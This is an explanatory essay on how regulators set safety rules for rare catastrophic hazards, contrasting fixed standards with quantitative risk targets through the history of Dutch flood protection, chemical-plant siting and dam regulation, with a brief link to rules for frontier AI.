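# Fixed safety standards and quantitative risk targets in regulating technologies that can cause catastrophes

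## Two ways to write a safety rule

Some technologies, such as dikes, dams and chemical plants, rarely fail but can kill many people at once when they do. Because failures are rare, a regulator cannot wait for accidents to show which operators are careful enough, and must define in advance what counts as safe. Regulators can do this in two basic ways. A *fixed standard* is a requirement on something observable, such as a design water level, a distance or a test result, and it applies without a new risk calculation for each case. A *risk target* is a number for how much risk is tolerable, and someone has to estimate the risk in each case and compare it with that number. Regulators of dikes, dams and chemical plants have decades of experience with both. Governments writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same choice.

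Dutch flood protection began with a fixed standard. After the flood of 1953, which killed 1,836 people, dikes in the west of the country had to withstand a water level that the sea had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year. Engineers call the yearly chance that a load, such as a water level, rises above a given value an *exceedance probability*. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), a Dutch handbook, since 2017 the law has instead limited the *flood probability*. This is the yearly chance that a stretch of flood defence fails, from any cause, and the land behind it floods, causing deaths or substantial damage.

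*How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008) sorts European policies on chemical plants into effect-based and risk-based ones. Under an effect-based policy, such as Germany's, the regulator judges a site by a reference accident. It can, for example, keep houses out of the zone that a burst tank would poison, which amounts to setting a fixed distance. Under a risk-based policy, the analyst considers many possible accidents and their probabilities. The Dutch authorities, for example, refuse a permit if it would leave hospitals, schools or more than two homes per hectare in an area where the yearly chance of death from the plant is above 1 in a million.

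Dam engineers have traditionally followed fixed rules for design floods, loads and safety margins. Another approach is to estimate how likely a particular dam is to fail and how many people would die if it did, then judge whether that risk is tolerable. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) encourage dam owners to add such an analysis to the traditional rules.

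An AI rule could also take either form. A fixed standard might include a *capability trigger*, a described ability that obliges the developer to act once a model has it or may have it. Company frameworks call this a capability threshold. For example, if a stated test showed that a model could help novices make a pathogen, the developer could not sell it without specified safeguards. A risk target would require the developer to show that the yearly chance of the model contributing to a disaster with more than, say, 1,000 deaths stays below a stated number. To show this, the developer would need a *risk model* that sets out each step from the model's abilities, through the actions of users or the model, to harm, and gives each step a probability.

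With a fixed standard, the regulator does most of the thinking before the rule takes effect. The operator builds to the required height or fits the required part, and an inspector can check the result directly. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a guard on a machine's moving parts. If good practice requires the guard, it must be there however briefly anyone uses the machine, so nobody calculates whether ten minutes without it would be safe.

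Under a risk target, the operator usually needs a *quantitative risk analysis*, which lists accident scenarios and combines their frequencies and consequences. The regulator has to judge this analysis and its assumptions, but the operator has more freedom to choose how to meet the target. A flood authority, for example, could strengthen the dike, widen the river or improve the evacuation plan, since each would lower the estimated risk to life. Under a rule that only prescribes a dike height, a better evacuation plan would not count toward compliance.

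### Basic terms

Safety regulators distinguish between hazard and risk, although people often use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. A *hazard* is something that could cause harm. *Risk* is the chance that the harm occurs, together with a measure of how bad it would be. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how often such tanks leak and who lives downwind.

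*Individual risk* is the yearly chance that a person at a given place dies from the hazard. Analysts calculate it for an imaginary person who is always there, so that the result depends on the place and not on anyone's habits. In Dutch chemical policy, as Jongejan describes it, this person is also unprotected, whereas the Dutch flood calculation allows for evacuation. Two equal individual risks may therefore rest on different assumptions about whether people can escape.

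*Societal risk*, which Dutch chemical policy calls group risk, is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. It can change while individual risk stays the same. If a school replaces a farmhouse beside a chemical plant, the yearly chance of death at that spot doesn't change, but one explosion could now kill two hundred children.

Analysts show societal risk with an *FN curve*, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose that a plant can have three accidents:

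| Invented accident | Deaths | Yearly frequency of this accident | Yearly frequency of at least this many deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe leak | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 111 in 100,000 |
| Burst tank | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 100,000 |
| Explosion | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The last column is a running total of the frequencies, starting from the bottom row. Only the explosion kills 500 people, so F is 1 in 100,000 there. The explosion and the burst tank both kill at least 50, which gives 11 in 100,000, and all three accidents kill at least 5, which gives 111 in 100,000. A plot with N along the bottom and F up the side looks like a staircase. It stays level at 111 in 100,000 up to 5 deaths, drops to 11 in 100,000 up to 50, then drops to 1 in 100,000 up to 500, where it ends. Both axes are usually logarithmic, with each mark ten times the one before, because otherwise the rare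 disasters would be hard to see.

Each of the three accidents contributes an average of 0.005 deaths a year, so a regulator who looked only at averages would have no reason to worry more about the explosion than about the leak. The FN curve keeps the accidents distinct, so a limit on the graph can treat them differently. HSE, for instance, proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented plant would meet this limit, because its estimated frequency for such accidents is about 1 in 9,100 a year.

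*ALARP*, or "as low as reasonably practicable", is a duty to keep reducing risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. The English Court of Appeal set this test in 1949, in Edwards v. National Coal Board, and required the owner to prove the gross disproportion. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not. Between these extremes, an operator may have to adopt a measure even if its costs exceed its benefits in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

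British regulators combine numerical limits with a requirement that risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For members of the public, the Health and Safety Executive regards an individual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. If the risk falls between those limits, the operator must still show that it is ALARP.

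### A dike that passes one rule and fails the other

A hypothetical dike can fail in two ways. Each year, the water has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rising over the top and a 1 in 500 chance of seeping through the sand underneath and washing away so much of it that the dike collapses. The law sets a fixed standard for the dike's height, which must be enough for the water level that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. The dike exactly meets this standard.

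Its flood probability is another matter. Adding the two chances gives

0.0001 + 0.002 = 0.0021 a year, or about 1 in 476.

Suppose further that 1 in 100 residents would die in a flood, after allowing for those who get out in time. Individual risk is then

0.0021 × 0.01 = 0.000021 a year, or about 2 in 100,000.

This dike would therefore miss the risk target of 1 in 100,000, on which Dutch flood law is based, by a factor of two. Adding the two probabilities slightly overstates the chance of a flood, since high water drives both kinds of failure and they can coincide. The error is small because the flood probability cannot be lower than that of seepage alone, so it lies between 1 in 500 and 1 in 476.

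The example also shows that the money should go toward preventing seepage. Raising the dike so high that no water could top it would still leave residents with a risk of 2 in 100,000. Improving evacuation enough to halve the deaths would lower the risk to 1.05 in 100,000, slightly above the target. Cutting the chance of seepage failure to 9 in 10,000 would meet the target without raising the dike.

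Real standards have had this gap. Jongejan warns against reading the exceedance probabilities in the old Dutch law as flood probabilities, partly because they covered only overtopping and applied to single dike sections. A polder floods if any section of the ring around it gives way. Both limitations made the true flood probability higher than the legal figure, but the Dutch also built many dikes higher than the law required, to save on later raising, which lowered it. Without a calculation, nobody could tell which effect was larger at a given place. For dams, FERC counts internal erosion, the washing-out of soil inside or under a dam, among the problems that traditional standards handle poorly, and warns that a dam that satisfies those standards may still pose an intolerable risk.

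A drawback of risk targets is that a flood probability of 1 in 500 is much less certain than the height of a dike. Engineers sample the soil at points that may be hundreds of metres apart and have to guess what lies between them. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection therefore treats a flood probability as a degree of belief that depends on present knowledge. It gives the example of a new dam. Once the reservoir has filled for the first time and the dam has held, engineers put the probability of a breach much lower, although the dam itself is the same. Similarly, an operator can sometimes meet a risk target by drilling more boreholes, without strengthening the dike.

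### Where the two forms meet

Fixed standards and risk targets are less opposed than the example may suggest. The fixed water level is already based on a probability, which is uncertain because Dutch records of high water cover perhaps a hundred years, and statisticians have to extrapolate far beyond them to estimate the level that the sea exceeds once in 10,000 years. For the Rhine, a government committee settled in the 1970s on an exceedance probability of 1 in 1,250 a year, which engineers translated into a design flow of 16,500 cubic metres per second. In 1993, according to the Dutch glossary *Waterveiligheid Begrippen begrijpen* (2017), another committee kept the probability but lowered the flow to 15,000. Engineers who designed dikes between those dates worked to a fixed flow that other people had estimated from a probability.

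A regulator can also start from a risk target and work back to a fixed standard. In the invented polder, a tolerable individual risk of 1 in 100,000 and a death rate of 1 in 100 among people caught in a flood allow a flood probability of 1 in 1,000. If the regulator allots 1 in 10,000 to overflow, 9 in 10,000 remains for seepage. Engineers can turn each share into dimensions, such as a crest height and a width of clay on the landward side, and a contractor can build to them without seeing the risk calculation. But if the premises of that calculation change, for example because the population doubles or evacuation becomes harder, the required height stays the same until somebody repeats the calculation.

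A risk target is also a bright line. If the target is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of 0.9 in 100,000 passes and one of 1.1 in 100,000 fails, even if the uncertainty in both is far larger than the difference between them. For the Dutch limit on chemical plants, analysts draw a contour on a map through the places where the individual risk is 1 in a million. For a developer who wants to build houses, the contour works the same way as a fixed distance from the plant.

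### Three separate questions

A regulator can decide separately what a rule measures, how to choose the number in it, and whether that number is binding or only guidance, but debates about the two forms often treat these three decisions as one.

Safety rules set limits at different points in the chain from a load, through a failure, to deaths. For flood defences, a design water level is at the start of the chain, a flood probability is in the middle and individual risk is at the end. A rule set later in the chain is closer to what people care about, but each step adds an estimate. The hypothetical dike met the standard for water level but not the one for individual risk. A capability trigger for AI is also near the start of its chain, because several steps separate a capability from an injury.

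What a safety limit measures does not determine how someone chose the number. HSE distinguishes three pure approaches. An equity-based approach sets a limit that nobody's risk may exceed, a utility-based approach compares the costs of a measure with its benefits, and a technology-based approach requires the best available controls. The Dutch water level of 1 in 10,000 was a fixed standard, but the committee behind it had weighed the cost of stronger dikes against the reduction in flood risk. The widely used individual risk limit of 1 in a million was chosen rather casually. Jongejan reports that it came from a cancer study by two researchers who needed some figure for negligible risk, and that it then spread through US health rules and around the world.

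The same number can also have very different legal force. The Dutch limit of 1 in a million around chemical plants has had legal status since 2004, and authorities must refuse permits that would breach it. HSE still relies on its framework of tolerable risk, but describes its figures as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". In the late 1990s the average risk of death from domestic gas in Britain was 1 in 1.5 million a year, inside the broadly acceptable range. But HSE took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because tenants faced the danger and could do little about it. US dam regulators call a decision "risk-based" if it follows from comparing an estimate with a criterion, and "risk-informed" if the estimate is one consideration among several. FERC wants risk-informed decisions.

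Fixed standards also vary in how strictly they bind. British employers normally have to follow recognised good practice, which often consists of specific physical precautions. But HSE lets them use other measures if they can show that those measures control the risk at least as well.

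## Turning a risk calculation into a fixed standard: Dutch dikes from 1953 to 2016

The storm surge of 1 February 1953 broke through dikes at 67 places in the southwestern Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. At Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, the sea rose to 3.85 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level (roughly mean sea level). The previous record there was 3.28 metres, from 1894. Until a few decades before the disaster, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood yet observed at each place (Van Dantzig, *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, 1956), which gave no assurance against a higher one.

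Some engineers had already moved beyond this habit. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) describes how Pieter Wemelsfelder, an engineer at the national water agency, Rijkswaterstaat, published a count in 1939 of how often high tides at Hook of Holland had passed each level since 1888. Each equal rise in level cut the frequency by about the same factor, so he could estimate the frequency of levels that nobody had seen. The pattern showed no sign of a maximum level. By 1946 Rijkswaterstaat also knew that almost 60 kilometres of dike in the province of Zeeland fell short of its requirements, but the authorities did too little about it.

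Within three weeks of the flood, the government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Committee (also called the Delta Commission). The Delta Committee (1962) rejected the highest recorded flood as a basis for design and asked how much worse the 1953 storm could have been. A higher tide alone would have added 44 centimetres to the water level. A less favourable storm track, worse timing and resonance in the North Sea would have brought the total increase to 1.15 metres and the water level to 5 metres above NAP.

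The committee also wanted to know how likely the sea was to exceed 5 metres, since an even worse storm was possible, but the sea had passed 3 metres only twice in a century of records. The Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam estimated that the level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year was 5.13 metres, but accepted 5 metres as "not entirely unacceptable". The committee adopted 5 metres and 1 in 10,000. It estimated the yearly chance of exceeding the 1953 level at about 1 in 300.

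### Finding the cheapest height

These studies gave a water level and its probability, but they could not show whether the protection was worth its cost. David van Dantzig, a mathematician who advised the committee, treated this as an investment problem. Higher dikes cost more to build but reduce the expected losses from floods, and the best height is the one at which the two costs add up to the least. The calculation uses these quantities:

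- X is the number of metres by which engineers raise the dike.
- I is the cost of each extra metre.
- P is the yearly chance that the sea rises above the level at which the dike breaks.
- α is the rate at which P falls as the dike gets higher.
- V is the value of everything that a flood would destroy.
- r is the yearly discount rate, which converts future losses into present money.

The building cost is I₀ + I·X, where I₀ is the cost of starting the work at all. Each extra metre reduces the chance of a flood by the same factor, so P = P₀·e^(−αX), where P₀ is the chance before the work. The average loss is P·V a year. A fund that earns interest at rate r has to hold P·V/r to pay out that amount every year without running down. The total cost is therefore

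C = I₀ + I·X + P₀·V·e^(−αX)/r.

Raising the dike slightly further costs I per metre and reduces the necessary fund by α·P·V/r per metre. As long as the saving is larger than the cost, it pays to keep building. But P falls as the dike rises, so the saving shrinks until the two are equal:

I = α·P·V/r, which gives P = r·I/(α·V).

The starting cost I₀ does not affect the optimal height because it is the same at every height. The optimal flood probability is higher where dikes are more expensive to raise and lower where a flood would cause greater losses.

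For Central Holland, the low-lying area that contains Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, Voorendt gives V as 24 billion guilders. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, part of an engineering textbook, uses a cost of 40.1 million guilders per metre, a discount rate of 1.5% after allowing for economic growth, and a value of 0.33 metres for 1/α. The last figure means that every 76 centimetres of height makes a flood ten times less likely. Then

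P = 0.015 × 40.1 million × 0.33 / 24 billion = 0.0000083 a year.

This is about 1 in 121,000, which the published calculation rounds to 8 in a million, or 1 in 125,000. The corresponding height is 5.83 metres above NAP. With the textbook's starting cost of 110 million guilders and starting height of 3.25 metres, and the committee's estimate that the sea exceeds 5 metres once in 10,000 years, the costs in millions of guilders are as follows:

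| Height above NAP | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost | Fund for future floods | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 m | 1 in 480 | 140 | 3,310 | 3,450 |
| 5 m | 1 in 10,000 | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| 5.83 m | 1 in 124,000 | 213 | 13 | 226 |
| 7 m | 1 in 4.3 million | 260 | less than 1 | 261 |

A dike that is 1.17 metres too high costs 35 million guilders more than the optimum, whereas one that is 0.83 metres too low costs 114 million more. This difference is a reason to build higher when the inputs are uncertain, so Van Dantzig recommended cautious values for the constants. In his 1956 paper, using the most unfavourable value of every constant at once gave a height of 6.73 metres. He thought this combination too pessimistic and regarded about 6 metres as sufficiently safe.

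Van Dantzig declined to put a price on a life and proposed multiplying V by some factor to cover both deaths and the disruption of society. He wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor. A factor of two would halve the optimal probability but require a dike only 23 centimetres higher. He also doubted whether an average was the right guide for a disaster so rare that a country could not count on good and bad luck evening out.

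### From 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 10,000

The formula assumes that a dike breaks as soon as the water passes a certain level, and that everything behind it is then lost. The Delta Committee called this the disaster level. The design level was the level at which a dike still had to be completely safe. A dike that met this requirement would have some strength in reserve, so slightly higher water would not necessarily break it. For Central Holland, the calculated disaster level was about 6 metres, and the committee therefore set the design level lower, at 5 metres.

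The committee used economics more to check this choice than to make it. It thought the cost estimates were too uncertain to determine the height, but concluded that a design level of 4.5 metres or lower could not be justified economically. It also compared flooding with other risks that society accepted, and asked whether the country could afford the work. Protecting the southwest would cost 2.0 to 2.2 billion guilders over 20 to 25 years, or less than 0.5% of annual national expenditure.

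The step from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 10,000 thus changed what the number measured, from the probability of a flood under simple assumptions to the probability that the water would exceed a given level. Voorendt describes the committee as assuming a factor of 12.5 between the two. On the curve used above, a water level 12.5 times rarer than the design level is 0.83 metres higher. A dike designed for 5 metres would therefore have to hold in almost every case until the water reached 5.83 metres. Nobody could check this assumption, because engineers did not yet know how to calculate a dike's failure probability. Van Dantzig disagreed and told the committee it would one day regret setting the standard so low.

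### Standards for other regions

For other stretches of coast, the committee compared the damage a flood could do there with the damage one could do in Central Holland, instead of repeating the cost calculation. It accepted an exceedance probability of 1 in 4,000 a year, about 2.5 times as large as Central Holland's, in the southwest, where dikes enclosed many small areas separately, and along the northern coast, where the land was higher.

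For the river dikes, the minister responsible for water told the province of Gelderland in 1956 to design for a flow in the Rhine with an exceedance probability of 1 in 3,000. Reinforcing the dikes to that standard meant clearing the houses and trees on and beside them. At Brakel, on the river Waal, the plan required the removal of 140 houses and the old town hall, and protests spread. In the 1970s a committee relaxed the standard to 1 in 1,250, partly to spare the landscape. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) reports that another committee, reviewing the standard in 1993, considered only 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250 because dike works had already done so much environmental damage.

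Stretches between the upper and lower rivers received a standard of 1 in 2,000, and small embanked areas along the Meuse in Limburg later received one of 1 in 250. PBL's *Dutch Dikes, and Risk Hikes* also attributes the differences to river floods being easier to predict than storm surges and fresh water doing less damage than salt water. The standards became law only in 1996, although Rijkswaterstaat had used the coastal ones in its designs for decades.

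The system was convenient for designers. The Delta Committee's report listed a water level for each place, such as 5.40 metres at Vlissingen and 6.20 metres at Delfzijl. An engineer looked up the level, added height for waves and soil settlement, and drew the dike. Under the 1996 law, managers tested their dikes every five years, and later every six, and each dike either passed or failed. PBL calls the standards "very useful for designing dikes" and says a policy based on flood risk would have needed more knowledge than was available in 1960. If the government had waited for that knowledge, it could not have given engineers a target for decades.

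### What the water level left out

The legal number described the load on a dike but not its strength, as the Expertise Network for Flood Protection explains. It therefore left out *piping*, in which seepage carries away the sand under a dike, and the sliding of waterlogged slopes. Engineers checked for both using fixed safety margins, but these checks did not produce a probability that they could add to the chance of overtopping.

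The old assessments also left out the length of a dike. According to Schweckendiek and Slomp (2018), in *Risk-based safety standards and safety assessment tools in the Netherlands*, they looked at representative cross-sections, whereas the new ones cover entire stretches. If 100 kilometres of dike protect a polder, and the soil under each kilometre has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving way each year, the chance that it gives way somewhere is about 1 in 100 a year. The real total is lower because high water presses on all these kilometres at once, so the failures are not independent, but a long dike is still more likely than a short one to contain a weak spot.

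The standards also did not change as the country grew richer. The original calculation used 24 billion guilders, about 11 billion euros without correction for inflation. Voorendt cites a 2005 valuation of 290 billion euros for goods in Central Holland. In the formula, doubling V should halve P. Van Dantzig had allowed for growth by lowering the discount rate, but his solution still returned the dike to the same flood probability after every reinforcement. Eijgenraam corrected this in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, arguing that when the economy grows, the expected yearly loss should stay within fixed bounds, so the flood probability has to fall as the potential damage rises. Eijgenraam and Morks (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, concluded that the legal standards rested on an incomplete and incorrect way of weighing flood damage against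 investment.

The public tended to mistake the legal numbers for flood probabilities. In 2007 a similar error caused alarm about the Hondsbossche and Pettemer sea defence in North Holland. New wave calculations showed that the defence failed its test, which allowed at most 1 litre of water per second over each metre of the crest in the design storm. The regional water authority and the province wanted emergency works that year, and the government consulted the Expertise Network for Flood Protection (ENW).

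ENW's *Advies over de veiligheidssituatie van de Hondsbossche en Pettemer Zeewering* (2007) objected to treating the chance of exceeding this test value as the chance of failure. One litre per second means only four or five waves coming over the crest during the whole peak of the storm. In an experiment near Delfzijl, a good clay layer with mediocre grass had withstood 50 litres per second for six hours, and the experts expected no more than about 20 at the sea defence. They agreed that the defence needed strengthening, but they saw no immediate danger of a breach and advised against large emergency works. Their one urgent concern was a strip of crest behind a steel wall that had been added earlier as an emergency measure. Falling water could scour a hole there if the surface was unprotected.

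### VNK2 and WV21

The exceedance probability overstated the danger at that sea defence, but national calculations showed that it usually understated the danger along the rivers. Most of the evidence came from two programmes. VNK2 estimated the failure probabilities of the existing flood defences and combined them with simulations of the floods that would follow. WV21 ("Flood protection for the 21st century") examined how much protection each area ought to have by 2050.

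VNK2 covered the area around 's-Hertogenbosch, where about 100 kilometres of flood defences protect some 420,000 people. The legal water level there had an exceedance probability of 1 in 1,250 a year, but VNK2 put the flood probability above 1 in 100. Piping accounted for about 80% of it, though the analysts' somewhat cautious model of piping may have made the figure too high. Kind, who carried out the cost-benefit study for WV21, used the VNK results available at the time to estimate flood probabilities for the rest of the country. On average, these were two to five times higher than the legal standards suggested. The committee of the 1950s had counted on dikes being much safer than the exceedance probability implied.

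For WV21, Kind took up Van Dantzig's question again with better data. Kind used more than 600 flood simulations instead of assuming that a flood destroys everything, and included about 7 million euros in the damage for each death, based on a survey of what Dutch households would pay to reduce their risk. Unlike the Delta Committee, Kind also counted the cost of stronger dikes in every region. In the part of Central Holland near Rotterdam, a flood in 2050 would cause about 75 billion euros of damage, and making it ten times less likely would cost 348 million. The optimal flood probability there was 1 in 13,700 a year. In the Betuwe, between the Rhine and the Waal, the damage would be almost as large, but the dikes are so long that the same improvement would cost 850 million, and the optimum was 1 in 2,700. A flood in the town of Zutphen would cause less than a tenth of the damage of one near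 Rotterdam, but its dikes were cheap to strengthen, so its optimum was 1 in 8,700.

Across all the areas, the ratio of damage to cost predicted the optimum well, as expected if Van Dantzig's formula is broadly right. *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) later added climate change, economic growth and repeated reinforcement to the formula. For 73 stretches of dike, the results agreed well with the optima the government had used to prepare its new standards. This suggests that the old system's main fault came from how the government used the original formula, more than from the formula itself. The committee applied it to one region, turned the answer into a water level, and extended that level to other regions by judgement.

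Along the central Rhine and Meuse, Kind found that the optimal flood probability was mostly between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, stricter than the legal 1 in 1,250. Along the northern coast it was around 1 in 500, far less strict than the legal 1 in 4,000. The individual figures were uncertain (an optimum of 1 in 2,000, for example, had an 80% confidence interval from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000), but the ranking of the regions held up when Kind varied the inputs. In 2008 a second Delta Committee had recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter because population and wealth had grown. Kind's results did not support a general increase, because the river areas needed more protection but many coastal areas already had standards stricter than the economic optimum. The government used both VNK2 and WV21 to set the flood probabilities that replaced the legal water levels in 2017.

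## Deriving a legal standard from tolerable risk: Dutch flood law since 2017

The new standards began with a limit on the risk to a single person. In April 2012 a motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government to prepare flood standards based on an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Slootjes and van der Most (2016), in *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland*, the technical account of the derivation, report that officials also considered 1 in a million, the limit around chemical plants, but found that it would require substantially more investment. The government adopted 1 in 100,000 as the minimum protection, to be achieved by 2050, for everyone behind a primary flood defence, one that holds back the sea, the large lakes or the main rivers.

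Analysts also had to decide how long a stretch of dike each standard should cover. The old law set one standard for each dike ring, a closed ring of dikes and high ground around an area, but flood simulations showed that the consequences depend heavily on where the ring breaks. In the Gelderse Vallei, in the centre of the country, a breach on the southern side would cause about 10 billion euros of damage and kill between 100 and 1,000 people, while a breach on the northern side would cause 25 to 50 million euros and kill at most five. The new law therefore divides the defences into 234 segments, on average 15 kilometres long, and sets a separate standard for each.

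### From individual risk to flood probability

The first calculation uses the formula

individual risk = flood probability × mortality × (1 − evacuated fraction).

Mortality is the chance that a person who is still in the area when it floods will die. The evacuated fraction is the share of residents who, on average, leave before the water arrives. Suppose that mortality is 0.01 and that 35% of residents get out in time, so that 65% remain. With individual risk set at its limit, the permitted flood probability is

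0.00001 / (0.01 × 0.65) = 0.00154 a year, or about 1 in 650.

The Expertise Network for Flood Protection prints this rearranged formula without the brackets around the last two factors. Anyone who follows it literally will multiply by 0.65 instead of dividing by it and get about 1 in 1,540, which wrongly implies that evacuation makes a stricter dike necessary. The table beside the formula uses the correct version. The same limit on individual risk can lead to very different requirements for dikes. In a small, deep polder that fills quickly, mortality can reach 0.1, and the maximum allowed flood probability is then 1 in 10,000 if nobody leaves. In a shallow polder with a mortality of 0.001, the maximum is 1 in 100 without evacuation and 1 in 10 if 90% of residents leave.

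Mortality depends mainly on how deep the water gets and how fast it rises. Analysts took both from simulated floods. The evacuated fraction is harder to estimate, because it depends on warning time, roads and the decisions of officials and residents. Analysts averaged it over several scenarios, always including a flood that comes without warning. They used low fractions for the crowded west and much higher ones along the rivers, and the government chose cautious values.

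The calculation covers every neighbourhood that a breach could flood, and the one with the highest risk determines the requirement for the segment. Mortality is averaged over the neighbourhood, so the risk on an unusually low street can be higher than the calculated risk. Analysts also had to allow for places that can flood from several directions. If two segments each have a flood probability of 1 in 1,000 and either could flood the same village, the village's flood probability can be as high as 1 in 500.

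### The cost-benefit analysis

The second calculation follows Van Dantzig's principle of minimising the combined cost of dikes and floods. For each segment, analysts estimated the damage from a flood in 2050 and the cost of making a flood ten times less likely. They counted 6.7 million euros for each death, and 12,500 euros for each resident of the flooded area to cover irreplaceable belongings, lost income and the trouble of evacuating. A flood that killed 1,000 people and affected 200,000 would therefore add 6.7 billion euros for the deaths and 2.5 billion euros for the residents to the material damage.

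The analysts assumed economic growth of 1.9% a year and discounted future costs and losses at 5.5%. Subtracting growth from the discount rate leaves a net rate of 3.6%, whereas the calculation for Central Holland used 1.5%. The optimal flood probability in Van Dantzig's formula is proportional to this net rate, so the higher rate alone would make the optimal probability 2.4 times as high. The choice of rate can therefore change the optimum as much as a large error in the estimated damage.

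The calculations use conditions projected for 2050, when the government expected more people and wealth behind the dikes and higher water in front of them. In the bill's explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2016), the government argued that a dike need not meet the new standard immediately, because the risks behind it had not yet grown to their 2050 size. This is reasonable for dikes that fall short only because of future growth, but it gives no reassurance about dikes that are already weak.

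For each segment, the government took the stricter of the two results. Cost-benefit analysis alone could leave a few families in a deep polder at high risk, because a flood there would destroy little. The limit on individual risk does not account for the number of people exposed, so on its own it would give a city no more protection than a village.

According to the Tweede Kamer memorandum, individual risk determined the standard for about 33% of segments and the cost-benefit analysis for about 66%. Most of the legal standards are therefore stricter than the individual risk limit of 1 in 100,000 requires, and they depend on contestable choices such as the discount rate and the value of a life. Slootjes and Wagenaar (2016), in *Factsheets normering primaire waterkeringen*, published both results for every segment, so readers can see which one determined the standard.

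### The check on societal risk

Neither calculation limits the chance that a great many people die at once, since the cost-benefit analysis counts only the average number of deaths. Analysts therefore drew an FN curve for floods. It covers the whole of the Netherlands because one storm can breach dikes in several places, and separate curves for each area would miss the combined death toll.

The experts compared the curve with a band of "orientation values" developed by the predecessor of the Expertise Network for Flood Protection. These values depend on how freely people choose a risk and what they gain from it, so they are higher for mountaineering than for living beside a factory. If all flood defences met the new standards, the yearly chance of a flood with at least 10,000 deaths would be about 1 in 100,000. The curve lay within the band, and the experts concluded that standards based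 on the first two calculations already kept national societal risk low enough.

The analysts nevertheless looked for dike segments with a fairly lenient standard and many potential deaths. Slootjes and van der Most acknowledge that the analysts had considerable freedom, because several methods could have turned the national curve into requirements for particular dikes. The chosen method identified six "hot spots", all in the southwest, where the large rivers meet the sea. Two protect the Alblasserwaard, and three others protect Rozenburg, Voorne-Putten and the Island of Dordrecht. The sixth, near Rotterdam, is segment 14-1 in the memorandum but 14-2 in the handbook of the Expertise Network for Flood Protection.

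The government made the standard for these six segments about three times stricter because that was the approximate difference between successive classes in the system it used for all the standards. Societal risk therefore played a much smaller and less formal part in deriving the standards than the other two grounds did.

Finally, the government discussed the results with regional authorities and took account of two installations whose flooding would have national consequences, the gas hub in Groningen and the nuclear power station at Borssele. It expected the chance of a flood killing more than 1,000 people to fall by a factor of nearly 50 once every defence met its standard.

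### What the law requires

The preamble to the act, Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (2016), mentions the 1 in 100,000 chance of death, but for most segments the binding requirement is a yearly flood probability. Parliament already took deaths and damage into account when it set that probability, so the manager of a dike, usually a regional water authority, does not have to show how many people would die or what a flood would cost.

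The law counts a flood only if it causes deaths or substantial economic damage, but does not say how much damage is substantial. In practice, engineers can assume that an area has not flooded in this sense if the average water depth in each neighbourhood stays below 20 centimetres. For some defences, the law limits the probability of something other than a flood. The Afsluitdijk, the dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the sea, could fail without immediately flooding any land, because there are more dikes behind the lake. The law therefore limits the probability of a failure that substantially increases the load on those dikes.

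This arrangement lies between a fixed standard and a risk target. The law fixes a flood probability, but the manager still has to estimate the dike's actual probability and compare the two. Managers can no longer argue case by case about the consequences of a flood. For example, two water authorities cannot justify different dikes by putting different values on a life.

The drawback, as with a prescribed dike height, is that the requirement stays the same when the population grows or evacuation improves, although a manager can present evidence for a higher evacuated fraction. The government confirmed to the Tweede Kamer during the 2025–2026 session that it considers every twelve years whether changes in the underlying assumptions, including evacuation, call for new standards. ENW's *Advies aan DGWB inzake evaluatie normen primaire waterkeringen* (2024) describes the calculations behind the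 standards as advice to the politicians who set them, so new inputs do not automatically change the standards.

### The lower limit and the alert value

Most segments have two legal numbers. The *lower limit* is the maximum permitted flood probability, and the *alert value* is a stricter number that serves as an early warning. "Lower" refers to the level of safety, since the lower limit is the higher of the two probabilities.

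The government introduced the alert value because strengthening a rejected dike often takes more than ten years. Under the old system, managers began planning only after finding that a dike failed the standard, and the work then took years while the dike aged and the water rose. Now a manager who finds that the flood probability exceeds the alert value must inform the minister and can apply for a subsidy while the dike still meets the lower limit.

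The limit of 1 in 100,000 on individual risk gives the lower limit, and the analysts then derived the alert value by using 1 in 200,000. The cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, gives the alert value first. A dike's flood probability is lowest just after a reinforcement and rises slowly until the next. The analysis uses a value between these extremes, called the median probability. When a dike passes it, about twenty years usually remain before the flood probability becomes economically unacceptable. The highest economically acceptable probability is two to four times the median probability, with a national average of 2.8, so the government set the lower limit one class less strict than the alert value.

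| | Lower limit | Alert value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Maximum permitted flood probability | Signal to prepare reinforcement |
| If individual risk decides | Based on 1 in 100,000 a year | Based on 1 in 200,000 a year |
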